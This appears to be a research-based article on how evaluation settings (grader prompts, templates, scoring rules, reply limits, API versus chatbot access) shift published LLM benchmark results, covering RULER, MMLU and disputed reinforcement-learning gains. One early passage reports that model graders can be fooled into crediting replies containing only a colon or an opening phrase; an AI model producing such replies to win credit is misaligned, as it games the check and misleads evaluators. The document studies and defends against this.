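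The right instruction for a model grader depends on the question. *HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026), a collection of tests for the memory systems of AI agents, uses separate grading prompts for different benchmarks. A grader that has passed a human check with one prompt needs another check when the prompt changes.

Model graders sometimes give credit to replies with no content. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that graders, including leading commercial models, could mark a reply correct when it was only a colon or an opening such as "Let's solve this problem step by step", even when they had the reference answer. The team greatly reduced the problem in its own graders by adding training examples that labelled such openings as wrong.

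A string rule that looks for a seven-digit number can't make this mistake. With a model grader, the risk is greatest for replies that hit the token limit early, since these may contain little more than an opening sentence. Testers can check for it by adding a few empty replies, single punctuation marks and bare opening sentences to the hand-labelled sample and making sure the grader rejects them all.

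## How these settings have moved published results

Hsieh and colleagues summarise each model's RULER results as one number, the effective context length. This is the longest input at which the model's average over the 13 tasks beats a fixed threshold of 85.6, the score of the chat version of Llama-2-7B at 4K tokens. The tested lengths double at each step, so a model that just misses the threshold at one length gets half the effective length of a model that just passes.

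The code page of Hsieh and colleagues lists a length of 64K tokens for Mistral-Large-2411 and 32K for Command-R-plus-0824. At 64K, Mistral-Large-2411 scored 85.9 and Command-R-plus-0824 scored 85.4. At 128K, the longest input length, Command-R-plus-0824 did better despite its shorter listed length, scoring 64.6 to Mistral-Large-2411's 48.1.

Command-R-plus-0824 fell 0.2 points short of the threshold. The average covers 13 tasks of 500 questions each, so 13 more correct answers on a single task, a gain of 2.6 points on that task, would have closed the gap. A small change to one task's prefix or reply limit could produce that gain. Chance could also produce it, because the standard error of an average over 6,500 questions can be as large as 0.44 points at this level.

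The mark is Llama-2's measured score, so it depends on Llama-2's template and prefixes. The table shows what the listed lengths would be if Llama-2 had scored slightly lower or higher. It covers every affected model except those whose scores come from other teams' papers.

| Model | Deciding score | Length with a mark of 85.3 | Length with the actual mark, 85.6 | Length with a mark of 86.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
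| Command-R-plus-0824 | 85.4 at 64K | 64K | 32K | 32K |
| GradientAI/Llama3 70B | 85.4 at 32K | 32K | 16K | 16K |
| InternLM2.5 7B | 85.5 at 8K | 8K | 4K | 4K |
| Mistral-Large-2411 | 85.9 at 64K | 64K | 64K | 32K |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 85.9 at 32K | 32K | 32K | 16K |
| GradientAI/Llama3 8B | 85.7 at 16K | 16K | 16K | 8K |

The mark for base models is 79.4. Qwen2-72B scored 79.8 at 64K, which would pass for a base model but fails for a chat model. The code page also applies the mark unevenly to scores from other teams. For example, it lists Qwen3-8B's effective length as 64K, although the model scored 82.1 there. The scores at each length are therefore a better basis for comparing models than the effective length.

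### Three versions of MMLU

In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, noticed that LLaMA-65B scored much lower on MMLU there than in its developers' paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traces the difference to three programs that ran the same questions in different ways.

All three programs put five solved examples in the prompt. MMLU's original code compared the probabilities of the four answer letters. HELM, Stanford's harness, took the most probable token in the whole vocabulary and gave credit only if it was the right letter. The leaderboard used the January 2023 version of lm-evaluation-harness, which compared the probabilities of the full answers, each consisting of a letter and its text. The table gives the percent correct.

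| Model | Original code | HELM | lm-evaluation-harness, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |

On the leaderboard, Falcon-40B scored 3.9 points higher than LLaMA-65B on MMLU, but with the original MMLU code it scored 7.8 points lower. Scoring full answers lowered the strongest models' scores and raised those of the weakest models, some of which had scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. These shifts are too large to be due to chance, because MMLU has about 14,000 questions, which keeps the standard error below half a point.

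The leaderboard's prompt also differed slightly, leaving out a line that named the subject and adding the word "Choices". This may have affected the scores too, but the scoring method is the more likely cause of the gap because it differed far more.

Contributors then changed lm-evaluation-harness to match the original code, and Hugging Face began rerunning every model. Hugging Face says it evaluated more than 11,000 models before archiving the leaderboard. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) introduced a separate leaderboard because published MMLU scores were still hard to compare. The new leaderboard uses one simple set of prompts and publishes every raw prompt and prediction.

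Even careful reuse of a benchmark can change the test. In *HELM Long Context*, Mai and Attia reused RULER's two reading tasks and its string-matching rule, with 100 questions per task. They set the input length to 128K words separated by spaces, while RULER measures length in each model's own tokens. Their inputs are therefore longer than RULER's at the same nominal length, so GPT-4.1's scores of 88% and 70% can't be compared directly with RULER's published figures. Mai and Attia had a similar difficulty comparing developers' own results, because the developers had used different versions of the needle test and Meta didn't specify which one it used for Llama 4.

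### Disputed gains from reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the rewarded replies more likely. Researchers report the gain as the score after training minus the score before it, so an error in the earlier score affects the gain directly. If the rule credits no incorrect replies, then

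reported gain = c₂(1 − r₂) − c₁(1 − r₁)

where 1 stands for the model before training and 2 for the model after it. Suppose the model answers 60% of the questions correctly both times, but training teaches it the expected format, so the share of correct replies that the rule rejects falls from 25% to 5%. The score rises from 45% to 57%, a gain of 12 points with no additional correct answers.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random. Its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. They think the training method strengthens habits the model already has, even when the rewards carry no information. For instance, the share of replies in which the model reasoned in computer code rose from 65% to over 90%. Random rewards often failed to help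 Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models.

In May 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu challenged *Spurious Rewards* and six other papers in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*. They compared each paper's score for the untrained model with official figures or independent evaluations and found most of the papers' scores too low. They suspected the causes were wrong formats, weak answer extraction, poor sampling settings and tight token limits. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, *Spurious Rewards* reported a baseline of about 49%, while an independent evaluation gave 64.3%. Training with random rewards raised the model's score to roughly 70%, only about 6 points above the independent baseline.

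That subtraction uses one evaluation for the score before training and another for the score after it. A reader objected that a better evaluation might add the same 15 points to both, leaving the gain unchanged. Chandak and colleagues agreed that testing all the models in one set-up would be better, but said that, to their knowledge, the teams had not released the trained models. They argued more narrowly that if better settings alone can raise accuracy, a higher score after training doesn't show better reasoning. Their evidence supports that point but can't establish how much of any particular gain was real.

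The *Spurious Rewards* team added new experiments in June 2025. The team's *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that their findings held across several prompts, which answers the charge that the gains depended on one bad prompt. It also reports that meaningless Latin filler text in the prompt raised the untrained model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt. This result supports the critics, because changing the prompt had nearly the same effect as training on random rewards.

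### Testing the trained models again

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) evaluated models before and after training in one framework, which the critique had not done. They used suitable chat templates, tuned the sampling settings for each model, and compared answers as mathematical expressions instead of exact strings. They averaged ten runs on small tests and three on larger ones. The table shows some of their results in percent correct.

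| Starting model | Training | MATH-500, before and after | AIME 2024, before and after | AIME 2025, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | SimpleRL-Zoo | 64.3, 76.9 | 20.7, 22.7 | 8.7, 10.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Oat-Zero | 64.3, 79.4 | 20.7, 28.0 | 8.7, 8.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Open Reasoner Zero | 64.6, 83.9 | 3.3, 19.7 | 0.0, 15.7 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | Open-RS3 | 84.9, 84.2 | 28.7, 29.7 | 22.3, 24.7 |
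| R1-Distill-1.5B | DeepScaleR | 84.9, 87.8 | 28.7, 37.0 | 22.3, 30.3 |

The outcome depended on the starting model. Base models still gained 12 to 20 points on MATH-500 in these examples, so poor measurement can't account for the whole effect of reinforcement learning. R1-Distill had already learned to reason from a larger model's worked solutions, and further training did little for it, except in DeepScaleR's case. The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement.

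Some of the baselines may still be too low. The base model Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 3.3% on MATH-500 in this evaluation, compared with 57.5% for its instruction-tuned version. A later study found that nearly all of this base model's replies ran to the token limit. The two evaluations used different prompts and token limits, but the 3.3% score could partly reflect a failure to stop and state an answer.

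### The same replies scored by different programs

*Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) isolates the effect of scoring. Lyu saved models' replies from before and after reinforcement learning and graded them with extraction code copied from public repositories, then again with Lyu's own program, which accepts a clearly stated answer either inside a LaTeX box or in ordinary text. Since the replies are the same, any difference between the gains from reinforcement learning under the two methods comes from grading.

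One comparison used 500 ARC-Challenge questions to test Qwen2.5-7B and the model that SimpleRL-Zoo trained from it. The testing programs gave conflicting results even on whether training had helped.

| Where the program looks for the answer | Gain from training, in points |
|---|---|
| Only in the last box | +30.6 |
| In a box or after phrases such as "the answer is" (Lyu's program) | +9.8 |
| In a box, then for letters elsewhere in the text | +1.0 |
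| On a line beginning "Answer:" | −1.8 |

The base model usually stated its answer in a sentence, while the trained model put it in a box, so the first program missed many of the base model's correct answers. Lyu's program missed some too, mostly where the model wrote out the chosen option on a separate line, so even 9.8 overstates the gain here. The last program looks for a format that Lyu did not request in either prompt.

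Across 46 comparisons on MMLU, MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge, the average gain was 22.5 points with the public programs and 4.0 with Lyu's. He concludes that 82% of the reported gain came from the answer format. The figure was 77% when language models read a sample of the replies without seeing the reference answers, so the result doesn't depend only on his extraction rules.

The 82% figure covers four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, all from related SimpleRL releases, and mostly scoring programs that check for a boxed answer first. With the program that also reads letters in the text, format accounted for 56% of the apparent gain. For a 32-billion-parameter pair trained by another method, it accounted for about 2%, because that base model already boxed its answers when asked. Lyu also chose the prompts and applied some programs to tests their developers don't use them for. The 82% is therefore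 good evidence that format can produce most of an apparent gain, but it isn't an estimate for any published score.

Scoring also can't settle the dispute over random rewards, because the model may have been trained on the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) examines whether MATH-500 problems leaked into Qwen's training data. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the text of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. The review lists memorised problems, the habit-strengthening effect and the model's existing mathematical strength as competing explanations, and describes the question as open.

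### From programming interface to chatbot

Testers usually reach commercial models through a programming interface (API), while most people use a chatbot on a website. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) compared the two for seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems on nine benchmarks. Between March and May 2026, they sent identical questions both ways within seconds of each other, five times each. They opened a new chat for every question and turned off memory and, where possible, tools.

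Systems scored 3.4 points higher on average through the API. The mean gap ranged from 1.9 points for Gemini 3 Flash Thinking to 4.6 for GPT 5.4 Thinking, about the same as the difference between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4 when both run through the API. Some systems also changed rank.

| Test | System | API | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande, everyday reasoning | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.4 | 88.3 |
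| WinoGrande, everyday reasoning | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87.3 | 89.0 |
| BBQ, social bias | GPT 5.4 Thinking | 92.8 | 90.8 |
| BBQ, social bias | GPT 5.3 Instant | 91.5 | 93.9 |

Some of these reversals may be due to chance, since the leads are small and the BBQ sample had only 200 questions. The correlation between the API and chatbot rankings averaged 0.52 over the nine tests, where 1 would mean the same order. Large differences between models carried over well, but small ones often didn't. The correlation was 0.96 on AA-Omniscience, where scores ranged from about 12% to 63%, and lowest, at 0.11, on MMLU, where all the systems scored between about 92% and 96%.

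Grading is an unlikely cause of the gap. Wang and colleagues removed the web page's formatting, used the same extraction and grading for both sets of replies, and checked 1,280 grades by hand, with 98.7% agreement. They also tried to reproduce the chatbots' behaviour through the API. The average size of the accuracy gap, ignoring which side scored higher, fell only from 6.5 to 6.4 points when they added approximate copies of the hidden system messages. Changing the sampling settings had no significant effect on accuracy, and changing the amount of reasoning had a significant effect in only one of the cases they tried.

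The companies may also serve different versions of a model in the two places, which outsiders can't check. The study therefore shows that the two products differ, but it doesn't show that the chatbot software makes the same model worse. It also weakens the argument that testers who use native chat templates see the same behaviour as users, because the chatbot may add instructions and other processing that testers can't reproduce.

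### Why error bars miss these shifts

Many benchmark reports give a standard error or a 95% interval. Suppose a model answers 400 of 500 questions correctly, but the scoring rule rejects 40 of those replies. The score is 360/500, or 72%, and its standard error is

√(0.72 × 0.28 / 500) = 2.0 points

The 95% interval runs from 68.1% to 75.9%, so it excludes the true figure of 80%. The standard error estimates how much the score would vary with a different set of 500 similar questions. It doesn't include the error from the scoring rule, which would reject about a tenth of the correct replies in every such set. With 50,000 questions, the interval would narrow to between 71.6% and 72.4% and would still exclude 80%.

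If b is the constant error that a setting causes, the typical total error is

√(standard error² + b²) = √(2.0² + 8.0²) = 8.2 points

The report would show an error of 2 points when the real one is about 8. Averaging repeated runs doesn't reduce this part of the error either, because every run shares the same template, prefix and scoring rule. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs because of a different source of error, the random seed, which alone changed scores on small mathematics tests by 5 to 15 points.

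In its AI 800-3 report, NIST, the US standards institute, recommends a more flexible family of statistical models, which it illustrates with 22 language models on three benchmarks. These methods often estimate uncertainty more precisely. But if all the data come from one template and one scoring rule, no statistical method can estimate the scores that a different template or rule would have produced.

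Error bars can also make a real effect of a setting look like chance. Suppose a looser rule raises a model's score on 500 questions from 72% to 76%. The two intervals, 68.1% to 75.9% and 72.3% to 79.7%, overlap, but they don't account for both scores coming from the same replies. If the looser rule changed 20 grades from wrong to right and none the other way, the standard error of the change is √(0.04 × 0.96 / 500), or 0.9 points, so the 4-point shift is well outside what chance would explain. Testers can avoid dismissing such effects by comparing settings question by question.

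### What to report

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced draft guidance on these tests, AI 800-2, in January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The guidance is voluntary and aimed mainly at technical staff. Its practices fall into three groups: setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, implementing and running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The settings in this dispute belong to the second group and their disclosure to the third.

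NAAIMES (2026), an international network of AI measurement bodies, published a best-practice document in July. The document does not cover tests of whether models refuse harmful requests, or how to interpret results.

Researchers who have compared settings make more specific requests. Hochlehnert and colleagues ask for the code, prompts and model outputs. Lyu wants researchers to name the extraction program used for every score and, when they claim a training gain, to state how often that program found an answer in the base model's replies. Wang and colleagues also ask testers to report whether they used an API or a chatbot. The table shows a sample record based on these requests for RULER's magic number task, with invented figures.

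| Item | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Finished prompt | The complete string for one question, including all special tokens, with the template's version |
| Answer prefix | The exact words, placed after the assistant marker, with no space at the end |
| Reply limit | 128 new tokens; 0.4% of replies reached it |
| Scoring code | Share of reference strings found, ignoring case; link to the exact version |
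| Replies without an answer | Refusals 0.2%, abstentions 1.0%, claims of absence 2.4%, empty replies 0% |
| Access and date | Public weights on the tester's own machine, with software versions and test dates |

A tester who compares several models should report how often each one's replies contain no answer. Ideally, the tester should also publish the replies so that anyone can regrade them, as Lyu did.

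### Testing a small grid of settings

A tester can estimate how much the settings matter by trying a few reasonable combinations. Only changes to the prompt require new replies, so two templates, each with and without a prefix, take four runs. The tester can then apply several scoring rules to the saved replies and, if decoding was greedy, cut them at different lengths to imitate shorter reply limits. With two rules and two limits, those four runs would give 16 scores per model.

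A small part of the benchmark is enough for the grid. For RULER, two tasks at the shortest and longest input lengths, with 100 questions per task at each length, would need 1,600 replies across the four runs, or about 4% of the usual 39,000. The grid should include both lengths because a setting can lower a model's score more on long inputs than on short ones.

The next table shows invented scores for two models, using one template and one reply limit.

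| Prefix and scoring rule | Model A | Model B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prefix, exact match | 58 | 70 | −12 |
| No prefix, recall-based matching | 81 | 74 | +7 |
| Prefix, exact match | 79 | 73 | +6 |
| Prefix, recall-based matching | 82 | 75 | +7 |

Without a prefix, regrading Model A's replies with recall-based matching raises its score by 23 points. The correct strings were therefore in those replies, though the tester should read a sample to check that the matching hasn't credited replies that list several answers or deny the correct one. With recall-based matching, the prefix adds only one point, so it probably changes the form of A's replies more than their correctness. A fair summary is that A leads by 6 or 7 points in three of the four settings, and exact match without a prefix rejects many of its correct replies.

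If the ranking changes between settings that have no identifiable fault, the tester should report that it depends on the setting. Either way, the tester should use separate questions to choose the main setting before seeing the final scores. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend tuning the sampling settings for each model, which is reasonable under the same conditions.
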